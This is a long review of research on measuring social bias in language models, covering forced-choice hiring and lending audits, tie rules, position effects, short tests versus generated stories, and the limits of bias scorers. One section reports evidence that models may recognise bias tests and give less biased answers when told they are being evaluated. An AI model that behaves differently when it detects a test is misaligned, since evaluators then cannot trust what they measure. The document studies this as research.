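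The researchers conclude that reasoning strengthens the bias. But a model that always picks option A has a parity gap of zero, because each group appears as option A half the time. If models choose by position more often when they can't reason first, the gap would shrink even if their underlying preference stayed the same.

When offered a third option, "Prefer not to answer", the ten models chose it for 80 to 100 percent of the BBQ questions but for at most 20 percent of the StereoSet ones. The researchers exclude these answers when they calculate the gap and report that the option has only a marginal effect on the remaining choices. The effect was marginal on StereoSet, but on BBQ the gap fell by more than five points out of 100 for nine of the ten models. Part of that fall is automatic, because an item with only neutral answers counts as zero.

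Leaving out neutral answers also hides how rarely a preference would affect anyone. Llama 3.1 70B declined to choose who should get a benefit 92 percent of the time. Even if every remaining answer had favoured women, their overall selection rate would have been only 8 points higher than men's, compared with 77 points under forced choice. But the remaining choices can still be unfair when the gap is small or many answers are neutral, and the researchers are right that the neutral rate alone is a poor measure of bias.

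Some models' answers described a choice as random when it wasn't. When Llama 3.1 70B described a choice about a benefit this way, it picked the same group 90 percent of the time after the options swapped places, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Even when told explicitly to answer randomly, it had a gap of 0.72. The newer Qwen3.6-35B followed that instruction much better, with gaps within 0.06 of zero on four of the five tasks.

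Larger models tended to have larger side-by-side gaps. Among 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation between size and gender gap was between 0.69 and 0.82 on three benchmarks and not significant on the other two. Those 12 models come from only six families. When the researchers included all 19 models, the correlation on the benefits benchmark fell from 0.82 to 0.34.

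### No reversal in hiring, lending or triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they presented each of 12 profiles under 40 names. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

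The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. They planned 36 contrasts, covering these four comparisons in three fields and three formats, and none was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk found. The uncorrected 95 percent interval for the rating difference, 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero, so a small advantage remains plausible.

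For the rankings, the researchers built four kinds of bundle. In two of them, the four applications differed only in either the race the name suggested or an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models tied all of these bundles. In the other two, the applications differed in quality, and the names came either from four racial groups or, as a placebo, from only one. The models never tied these. The evidence on how models rank applicants of different races therefore comes only from the bundles in which quality varied.

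In those bundles, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 in standardised units, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the data are too imprecise to establish that position matters more. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order, so every group benefited equally. A tester who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake the advantage of being first for racial bias, since it is larger than the 0.067 positions in Lukk's study.

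They also caught a mistake in one of their own checks. With a reworded instruction, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But names had been assigned to applications unevenly, and the applications with Black names were weaker from the start. Under the original wording, they averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

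### What the null result rules out

Vohra and Ravikiran, like Kumar, planted disparities of known size to see what their test could detect. They planted theirs in the triage rankings. The test estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, as it did at 0.05. The method works for large disparities but is unreliable at about the size in dispute.

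The stronger evidence is an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, here the size of Lukk's effects, and then checks whether the whole 90 percent interval lies within it. For Black applicants in the hiring rankings, the estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, which gives

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or about −0.036 to 0.052.

Both ends of the interval lie within the margin of 0.067, so the data rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported. For hiring ratings, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.084 points and the margin is 0.090, so the data rule out an advantage as large as the one Lukk reported, but not one almost as large.

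This exclusion is narrow. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 applied to Asian claimants, while the precise hiring estimate is for Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking penalty. The researchers disclose that they added most of the hiring rankings after seeing an inconclusive first result. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067.

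Names were the only cue, and the researchers didn't measure how well each model inferred race from them. Four of the five models answered with reasoning turned off, the condition in which *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found smaller gaps. When the researchers reran two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but they didn't rerun the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran never forbade ties, so their result doesn't contradict the large gaps found under forced choice.

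### What happens when ties are forbidden

Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the rule on ties in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and added a final section on community activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or no particular one. Nine models compared each of these résumés with a copy that lacked the section, in both orders, under instructions that forbade, allowed or encouraged ties.

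Seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons when the instructions permitted it. When the instructions forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with the extra section, which won 65 percent of the time when it suggested no ethnic background and 59 to 63 percent when it suggested one. Forced choice produced a selection ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, meaning 39 selections for every 100 of the comparator's, which would look like severe discrimination in a real hiring process.

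Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious because it disappeared once ties were possible. The models identified the intended background 76 percent of the time, so they hadn't simply missed the cues. When the models scored résumés separately, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100.

However, position can't fully explain the ratio. If each pair appears in both orders, a habit of choosing the first résumé helps both sides equally and pushes the ratio towards 1. Something in the text must also have affected the choice. It could have been the ethnic cue or some other difference between the added passages, and we can't tell which from the forced-choice result.

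Adding a neutral option changed the result just as much in a test of GPT-4o, an older model. *Utility* comparisons had suggested that it valued lives differently by country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with two scales. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, GPT-4o ranked the countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

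### Whether models recognise the test

Ties and equal splits might also arise because a model recognises a bias test and gives the answer its training rewarded. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request had been for. When the models picked from a list that included a fairness test, they chose that option for every obvious racial comparison and 70 percent of the disguised ones, but also for 74 percent of the placebo bundles, which contained no racial comparison. When they answered in their own words, they named a fairness test for 89 percent of the obvious comparisons, 2 percent of the disguised ones and 5 percent of the placebos. Seeing the option on the list had prompted the suspicion, so the disguise probably worked better than the first set of results implied.

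Lukk thinks the models may have split money equally because they recognized a bias test, since they rarely did so when the requests differed in the cause of the need instead of the name. But most people consider it relevant whether someone lost a job through layoffs or drinking. A hobby is a better comparison because, like race, it is irrelevant, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied applications every time when they differed in hobby. This still doesn't show whether recognition explains the equal treatment, because the models described the hobby comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89 percent of the time, as often as the racial ones.

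Telling the model that it is being tested gives more direct evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values affect their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Measured bias fell for almost all the models in that experiment. The paper measured a different kind of bias, but a hiring audit could easily add the same sentence.

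### Does comparison reveal a preference or manufacture one?

The argument that forced choices reveal hidden bias comes from psychology. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of BBQ's ambiguous questions. But when they asked it to assign Julia and Ben to lead workshops on weddings and management, it tended to give weddings to Julia and management to Ben. Yes-or-no questions about one person at a time produced less bias. They argue that choosing between people exposes associations that safety training covers up.

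Separate ratings can miss preferences because a coarse scale forces many ties. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a model judging speech gave the same score to a recording with and without added silence about 85 percent of the time. In direct comparison, its preference for the padded version was 0.07, where 0.5 means indifference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model compared pairs of answers that differed in quality but had received equal scores when rated separately. It picked the better answer 78.5 percent of the time.

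Separate judgements can show bias too if the scale is finer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The average estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and assigned recruiter role. Some of the difference came from adjectives such as "technical" and "understanding", which also differed between the versions. When the adjectives were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

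The opposing argument is that comparison can magnify trivial differences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that judge models' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone grew stronger when they compared two answers directly. By contrast, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that human evaluators relied more on individual performance, and less on group stereotypes, when they assessed candidates jointly. This fits the role of missing context described above. Joint evaluation helps when the candidates' records give the evaluator something relevant to compare, but most forced-choice bias tests remove all relevant information except group membership.

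The forced choices in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* are too consistent to be random guesses, so the models do have associations that single questions often miss. But the size of a forced-choice gap is a poor guide to how much those associations would matter between applicants with different qualifications. A consistent tie-break can still cause harm. If a man and a woman are equally qualified for a job and the employer's model always picks the man, women lose every such tie. The employer could avoid this by letting the model report a tie and then drawing lots.

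### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The studies control for different things:

| Study | Option order | Ties | Recognition of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Compare, or Not to Compare* | Both orders | Forbidden, or "Prefer not to answer" | Not measured |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rotated | Always allowed | Obvious and disguised versions, with follow-up questions |
| Chen and Xiao | Both orders | Forbidden, allowed or encouraged | Not measured |

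A decisive experiment would also vary how much better one applicant is than the other. Suppose the odds that a model chooses applicant A over applicant B follow

log-odds = βd + γg + δs,

where d is A's advantage in years of experience, g is 1 if A belongs to the favoured group and B doesn't (−1 if the reverse), and s is 1 if A comes first and −1 if second. The ratio γ/β is then the amount of extra experience that the other applicant needs to draw level.

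Suppose a year of experience has weight β = 1, the model's preference for one applicant has weight γ = 0.1, and there is no position effect. If the applications are otherwise identical and the model samples its answers, it chooses the favoured applicant 52 percent of the time. At temperature zero, where it always gives the likelier answer, it chooses that applicant every time and the parity gap is 1, even though about five weeks of extra experience for the other applicant would cancel the preference. If γ were 2, the gap at temperature zero would still be 1, but the other applicant would need two extra years. If we add a position effect of δ = 0.5 to the first case, the model at temperature zero always picks whoever comes first, and the parity gap falls to 0 although the preference hasn't changed.

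The tester would increase d in small steps, run every pair in both orders, and forbid ties in half the runs. A neutral answer should mean that the applicants are equal, so "Prefer not to answer" is unsuitable. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models' preferences in moral dilemmas, offers "Equal" and "Depends" as separate answers. Some pairs should differ only in a hobby, to show how strongly an irrelevant detail can affect a choice. The tester should tell the model in a random half of the prompts that they are part of a test.

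If comparison reveals a real preference, the favoured group should keep its advantage against slightly better applicants, whether or not ties are allowed, and group membership should affect the choice more than a hobby does. If models also suppress the preference when they recognise a test, the effect should shrink when the prompt mentions one. If forced choice creates the preference, the advantage should appear only when the applicants are equally good and the model cannot call a tie. So far, tests have covered only some of these conditions. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* forces choices between people about whom the model knows almost nothing beyond their group. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the applicants' quality but always allowed ties, while Chen and Xiao varied the rule on ties but kept the qualifications equal.

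## Short-answer tests and the longer text people ask for

In the tests in the previous section, the model answers with a number, a letter or the name of a group. People mostly ask chatbots for something longer, such as a story, a cover letter or advice. Developers still use short tests to describe how biased their models are in general. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that Google and Anthropic both ran models on BBQ and presented a lower score as an improvement in bias. A lower score benefits users only if models that do better on BBQ also write less biased text.

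Studies from 2021 and 2022 gave reasons to doubt this. Researchers then often measured bias inside a model using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. For example, they checked whether the numbers for "she" were closer to those for "arts" than to those for "maths". Goldfarb-Tarrant and co-authors compared such measures in English and Spanish with bias in two applications, hate-speech detection and working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found little correlation. Cao and co-authors reached a similar result for 19 models, mostly variants of BERT and GPT-2. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and notes an exception, a 2021 study in which Xisen Jin and co-authors found that bias did carry over. Delobelle and co-authors attributed the conflicting results to incompatible measures. Most of these studies retrained the model for each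 application, whereas people today usually type a prompt.

### One short test and three kinds of text

Lum and colleagues tested the link between gender and occupation. Their short test gives the model a prompt such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities that the next word is any of 11 male words, such as "he" or "boy". It does the same for 11 female words, then scales the two totals to sum to 1. The test covers 20 occupations in which most workers are men and 20 in which most are women.

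For the longer text, models were asked to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a persona (a sketch of an imaginary user, which designers use to plan products) and a paragraph for people learning English, with limits of 1,000, 150 and 100 tokens respectively. Most models wrote 30 texts for each occupation and task. Texts without gendered pronouns were dropped. The rest counted as male if more than half of their gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise.

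Three measures then apply to both kinds of output:

neutrality = average of |p_m − p_f|

skew = average of (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = average of (p_s − p_a)

The averages run over occupations. In the short test, p_m and p_f are the probabilities of male and female words, and in the longer text they are the shares of male and female texts. For each occupation, p_s is the figure for the gender that holds most of the jobs and p_a is the figure for the other gender. Despite its name, the neutrality score rises as a model becomes less neutral. A model that makes every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman scores 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype. A model that makes every carpenter and every nurse a woman scores 1 for neutrality, −1 for skew and 0 for stereotype.

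The nine models were three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. Lum and colleagues couldn't get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 or Mixtral, so the comparison with the short test covers the other seven. The table gives the rank correlation between short-test scores and scores on each longer task. A correlation of 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

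| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

None of these is statistically significant, and their average is 0.12.

Lum and colleagues also imagined a buyer who uses the short test to choose the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version scores as the least biased on every measure in the short test. In the longer text, it was the least biased in three of the nine combinations of measure and task, which is what random choice would achieve on average. Among all seven models, the model that did best on the short test was never the least biased in the longer text. Random choice would be right in 1.3 of the nine combinations on average, and would miss all nine about a quarter of the time if they were independent.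 The short test therefore didn't do measurably worse than chance.

Part of this comparison is questionable because Lum and colleagues count the lowest skew as the least biased, even when it is negative. A model that made every character female would therefore rank as the least biased.

### How much seven models can show

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.75 to 0.75. If the true correlation were 0.6, which would make the short test quite useful, a study of this size would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time. A study would need about 20 models to find one 80 percent of the time, and more if the models came in families, as these did.

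The data support the paper's claim that there isn't yet evidence to justify using short tests as a proxy for bias in real use, but they can't establish that short tests are useless for comparing models. Developers who publish short-test scores to support claims about their products need evidence that the scores reflect bias in real use.

Results on the longer tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another. Averaged over the three measures, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. These figures cover all nine models but are nearly as imprecise as the earlier ones. If they are right, replacing the short test with a bedtime-story test wouldn't help a teacher who wants English exercises.

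All three tasks also reduce each text to the gender of its main character. A story about a girl who becomes an engineer but needs her brother to do the calculations would be counted as going against the stereotype. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024) used 11,948 essay-style prompts and examined the models' reasoning as well as their answers. It found two patterns that a pronoun count can't detect. The five models it tested often favoured some groups, and they were overly protective of traditionally disadvantaged groups while neglecting others.

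### Turning multiple-choice questions into stories

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) kept the stereotypes but changed the task. (Jin also led the Korean adaptation of BBQ described earlier.) In one BBQ item, a man and a woman drop out of graduate school. The researchers rewrote the next sentence so that "one" plans to marry and adopt children while "the other" has a job offer from an uncle. The model being tested continues the story, and GPT-4 then reads the result and answers the original BBQ question about who did what.

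Each story has two versions that introduce the two people in opposite orders. The pair counts as neutral if neither continuation makes clear which person has which role, or if the model assigns the roles by order of mention. The bias score is the share of stereotyped outcomes minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones. A pair counts half if only one continuation makes the roles clear.

GPT-4o's English results show how this works. It followed the stereotype in both versions of 22.5 percent of pairs and reversed it in both versions of 7.0 percent. In 7.2 percent, one story was stereotyped and the other undetermined, and in 6.0 percent one was counter-stereotyped and the other undetermined. The remaining 57.3 percent were neutral. The bias score is therefore

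(22.5 + 3.6) − (7.0 + 3.0) = 16.1 points.

In stories, all ten models leaned towards the stereotype, by 10 to 18 points in English and 13 to 25 in Korean. GPT-4o had the lowest bias on multiple choice in English, at 1.9 points, but the third-highest in stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second-highest bias on multiple choice and the second-lowest in stories. Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the scores and found no relationship between the two kinds of bias in English and a slightly negative one in Korean (p = 0.048). When the models are ranked by their published averages on each test, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.03 in English and −0.72 in Korean, so the Korean order is close to reversed.

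GPT-4 may have misread some of the stories. It was 97 percent accurate on BBQ's own passages, but those are only a few sentences long. Still, its errors would have to differ a lot from one model's stories to another's to turn a positive correlation into −0.72.

### What the "unknown" option hides

The published scores suggest a simpler explanation for the reversal. Each "unknown" answer to an ambiguous BBQ question counts as zero bias, so a model that answers "unknown" 98 percent of the time can't score above 2 points, however it answers the rest. The overall score therefore combines how often a model gives an answer other than "unknown" with whether those answers tend to follow stereotypes or go against them.

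Dividing the score by the share of questions on which the model picked a person isolates the lean. On this scale, 1 means that every such answer followed the stereotype. Four of the ten models illustrate the difference in Korean:

| Model | "Unknown" answers | Multiple-choice bias | Lean when it picks a person | Story bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
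| Claude 3 Haiku | 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Across all ten models, the correlation with story bias rises from −0.72 to 0.85 in Korean and from −0.03 to 0.39 in English. The newer models may have learned to decline ambiguous questions without learning to write more even-handed stories, and a request for a story gives them little reason to decline.

This recalculation suggests a hypothesis to test on other models, because it was done after the fact and the English correlation isn't significant. GPT-4o's English lean is based on only about 2 percent of its answers, and those are unlikely to come from a random sample of the questions. Differences in ability could also explain the pattern. A weaker model may guess more on multiple-choice questions and lose track of its characters in stories, and both would pull its scores towards zero.

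### Agreeing with a stereotype and completing one

Pandey and Chhetri used pairs of Nepali sentences to compare models' agreement with stereotypes with the text they generate. They asked seven models to rate their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100, then to continue the first six words of the stereotyped sentence. The models preferred the stereotyped sentence in 36 to 43 percent of pairs but, according to the paper, completed the prompt in a stereotyped way about 74 to 76 percent of the time. Agreement with a stereotype only weakly predicted a stereotyped completion, and the relationship was often negative.

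The second half of that comparison is hard to trust, and the weak correlation may come from how the completions were scored. Pandey and Chhetri labeled a completion stereotyped if its word-overlap similarity to the original stereotyped sentence was above 0.7 and higher than its similarity to the other original sentence. But the average similarity they report is about 0.22. If 74 percent of completions had scored above 0.7, the average would be at least 0.52, so the figures can't all be right as described. Word overlap also can't distinguish repeating a stereotype from rejecting it, because "it is a myth that Dalits may not enter temples" shares most of its words with the claim it denies.

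Answer format can change the results of a bias test even when the text stays short. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same BBQ questions to three small models as multiple choice, as an agreement scale and as an open question, and found that some rankings of the models reversed. In one item, a boy fears failing because maths is too hard, while a girl asks to move up to advanced maths. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" in the multiple-choice version. On the agreement scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, but it answered "The boy" to the open question. Studies that compare a multiple-choice test with a story change both the format and the length, so length may not explain the whole difference.

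### Evidence that bias does carry over

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple found very strong correlations. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, and had the model choose which occupation the pronoun refers to. An occupation's bias is the rate at which the model picks it when the pronoun is male minus the rate when it is female. If a model picks "carpenter" in 80 percent of sentences with "he" and 30 percent with "she", the bias is 50 percentage points.

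They measured this from next-word predictions and again by asking multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in each of four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B). It stayed at 0.97 or above when the models reasoned step by step. In a separate test with BBQ questions, the correlations were also high for age and socio-economic status but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

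A high correlation means the pattern across occupations stayed the same, but the size of the bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 points in next-word predictions to 10 in plain multiple-choice questions, even though the correlation was 0.94. A strong enough prompt could also reverse the pattern. When Sivakumar and colleagues began each prompt with opposite stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men", the correlation dropped to −0.80 in Llama 3 70B, although it stayed at 0.87 in Falcon.

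Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, also found a strong link. Their measure is the probability that a model continues a prompt about one word with another, relative to a fixed list of alternatives. Across 399 words, a pleasantness score built from this measure correlated at 0.73 with the ratings Mistral-7B-Instruct produced when prompted for them. However, most of the words are unrelated to social groups, and the ratings are very short answers.

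### How both results can be true

Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, while Lum and colleagues compared whole models. These comparisons can easily give opposite answers. In this invented example, each number is the male share minus the female share, and the last column averages their sizes:

| | Carpenter | Lawyer | Nurse | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, short test | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.57 |
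| Model B, short test | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| Model A, stories | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.27 |
| Model B, stories | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.60 |

Within each model, the short test and the stories rank the occupations in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But a buyer who relied on the short test would choose model B, which writes the more biased stories. Almost any model trained on English text will associate carpenters with men and nurses with women, so a high correlation across occupations is easy to get, while ranking models depends on much smaller differences between the models.

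Lum and colleagues' appendix allows a partial check, because it also compares occupations within each Llama 2 model. When they averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, the stereotype scores for personas and English exercises correlated with the short test at 0.67 to 0.89. The scores for bedtime stories correlated negatively, at −0.65 to −0.20. That could happen if the short test leaned towards men in most occupations and the stories leaned towards girls. The most stereotyped occupations would then be men's jobs in the short test and women's jobs in the stories. Skew, which doesn't depend on which gender the stereotype favours, correlated positively with the short test for all three tasks, at 0.33 to 0.66.

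These figures should be treated with some caution. The stereotype correlations for personas and exercises fell to between 0.01 and 0.24 when the researchers compared a single wording on one side with the average of ten on the other. This drop is hard to explain, because correlations between single wordings on both sides were mostly much higher, and an average should resemble the wordings that went into it.

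Studies also differ in how much they change the task. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same two possible answers throughout. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, moved from direct completions to step-by-step reasoning and then to tasks where the model acted as an agent. On average, prompts' bias scores in direct completions had a correlation of 0.61 with their scores in step-by-step reasoning, but only 0.34 with their scores in agent tasks. About 38 percent of the prompts with a large bias in agent tasks had produced little violent text in direct completions. A tester who used direct completions to decide which prompts to follow up would have missed them.

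Short tests are therefore better suited to finding which occupations or stereotypes to examine in longer text, for instance when starting a search for prompts that elicit bias. The evidence for using them to choose between models is much weaker, and a score that rewards "unknown" answers may even favor the model whose longer text is more biased.

### What happens with real requests

Bedtime stories and personas are still prompts that researchers invented. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used real conversations, which OpenAI has access to, to study whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. The researchers took the first message from these conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name, such as one that suggests a woman instead of a man.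 They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

A judge model compared the replies in pairs and decided whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Education projects for a woman and engineering projects for a man would be a stereotyped pair. But ChatGPT can give either answer to either name, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs. If 5 pairs in 1,000 fit the stereotype and 4 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.1 percent.

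The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and millions of replies. The net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent over a random sample of English prompts. The researchers also sorted about a third of the prompts into 66 common tasks. Rates differed considerably between tasks and were highest for open-ended ones such as writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent on stories, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Four models had roughly 3 to 12 times less bias after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers, than before it. Response quality, such as accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

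These rates are much smaller than the 10 to 25 points in Jin and colleagues' stories, but the two studies measured different things. Eloundou and colleagues varied the user's name, while Jin and colleagues examined which character got which role. If ChatGPT made every engineer in every story a man, regardless of the user's name, the name test would show no difference. The different methods may explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst result for stories in OpenAI's study and one of the best in Jin and colleagues'. The prompts also differed. Jin and colleagues chose situations that involve a stereotype, while many real requests are about things like debugging code, where a name can make little difference.

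Even at 0.1 percent, a million replies would contain a thousand more stereotyped differences than reversed ones, and no single user could detect the pattern from their own chats. The figure leaves out other cues to a person's group, such as dialect or the topics they raise, and anything that happens after the first reply. Outside researchers can apply the method to other models that use names, but they can't reproduce OpenAI's results because the chats are private.

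OpenAI's study doesn't compare its rates with scores on a short-answer test, so it can't show whether one predicts the other. Its estimates also depend on the judge model. The judge's ratings of harmful gender stereotypes closely matched the average ratings of a diverse group of people. The match was weaker for race, so the low rates of racial stereotyping are less certain than those for gender.

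## Scoring text for biases the scorer was not built for

The judge model in OpenAI's study matched people's ratings more closely for gender stereotypes than for racial ones. A difference like that can change the result of a bias test. Suppose a model writes biased text in 30 percent of its outputs about group A and 18 percent of its outputs about group B. A scorer that catches half of the biased text about A and 90 percent of it about B will flag 15 percent of the outputs about A and 16.2 percent of those about B, which makes B look like the worse-treated group.

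In general, the rate that a scorer reports for a group is

r = s × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the true share of biased texts, s is the share of those texts that the scorer catches, and f is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. A comparison between two groups is safe only if s and f are about the same for both. Testers rarely know either number, least of all for a bias type that nobody had in mind when they built the scorer.

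### Five kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer counts words. In one version, which Sheng and colleagues used in their 2021 survey, the tester supplies a list of female terms and a list of male terms. For every other word w in the generated text, a program works out how often w appears within 20 words of each list, and the score is

average of |log (P(w | female terms) / P(w | male terms))|.

A score of 0 means that every word appears equally often near both lists. The score doesn't reflect whether an association is harmful, so "pregnant" near "she" can raise it as much as "hysterical" does. It also misses any mention of a group that isn't on the lists, so a tester interested in caste would have to write new lists.

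A sentiment scorer rates the tone of a text as a number. The popular tool VADER uses a word list and some rules to give a score from −1 to 1, and testers usually count scores of −0.05 or lower as negative. But the tone of a sentence can differ from the attitude it expresses toward the people in it, so a kind sentence about a funeral may well score as negative.

Regard classifiers address that problem by labelling the impression a sentence gives of a group as negative, neutral or positive. But the original classifier was trained on examples about only a few groups, so it may mislabel text about others.

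Toxicity classifiers estimate how likely people are to find a text toxic. The best known is Perspective API, made by Google's Jigsaw unit. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) notes that such classifiers rely too heavily on particular words and overestimate the toxicity of harmless sentences like "I'm a gay man". *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) looked at comments on which Perspective and human raters disagreed. Of the comments that Perspective rated as more toxic than people did, 82 percent contained profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Attacks on identity groups were the largest category, at 39 percent, among comments that people scored high and Perspective scored low.

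These classifiers still tend to score too low. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked people to rate the toxicity of several hundred sentences from 1 to 7. Perspective's scores were on average 0.82 points below people's ratings, and those of Detoxify, another classifier, were 1.03 points below. Judge models were off by 0.16 points. Part of the difference may come from converting the classifiers' probabilities to the 1-to-7 scale, because a 50 percent chance that people find a text toxic isn't the same as a toxicity of 4 out of 7.

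A judge model takes the text and written instructions and returns a label or score, often with an explanation. It is the most flexible of the five because a tester can adapt it to a new bias type by changing the instructions, but it covers only the biases those instructions cover. Under the stereotype-detection prompt in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), the judge first decides whether the sentence names a group defined by gender, race, age or religion. If it doesn't, the judge has to answer most of the later questions with "not-applicable". A judge that follows this prompt exactly could miss an insult to disabled people.

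### Sentences that pass

A sentiment, regard or toxicity scorer is unlikely to flag "Asians are good at maths", because the sentence is friendly in tone, gives a good impression of Asians and contains no insult. *StereoDetect* (2025) defines a stereotype as an overgeneralised belief, prevalent in society, about a social group. The sentence fits that definition, which does not require the belief to be unflattering. If a model writes such sentences only about Asians, a sentiment test will score the model as favouring them.

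An omission is harder still to detect. A chatbot might recommend the same drug to two patients but warn only one of them about a dangerous side effect. Both replies could be polite and contain no bad sentences. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used judge models to look for both false statements and omissions in medical answers. The judges had to quote the passage containing a false statement, which they couldn't do for an omission. A scorer is more likely to catch an omission if it compares the two replies side by side, as OpenAI's judge did.

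Caste insults often use ordinary words. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), an Indian study of caste bias, gave models sentences with a blank to fill in. One model completed a sentence with "Dalits should not be allowed in temples". Another completion linked the Chamar caste with "unclean" work. Neither relies on a swear word or a threat, so a scorer has to connect temples and cleaning with the history of caste to recognise the insult. Dutch government documents pose the same difficulty. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The "10th Juror"* that a sentence in such a document can be formally polite and still attach suspicion or incompetence to a group.

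### A bias score that measured variety

Some scores change for reasons unrelated to bias. For their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues generated text from three small models, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, using four ways of choosing the next word. Greedy search always takes the most likely word. Beam search keeps the 16 most likely partial sentences and returns the best one at the end. Top-k sampling picks at random from the 40 most likely words, and nucleus sampling picks from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 95 percent.

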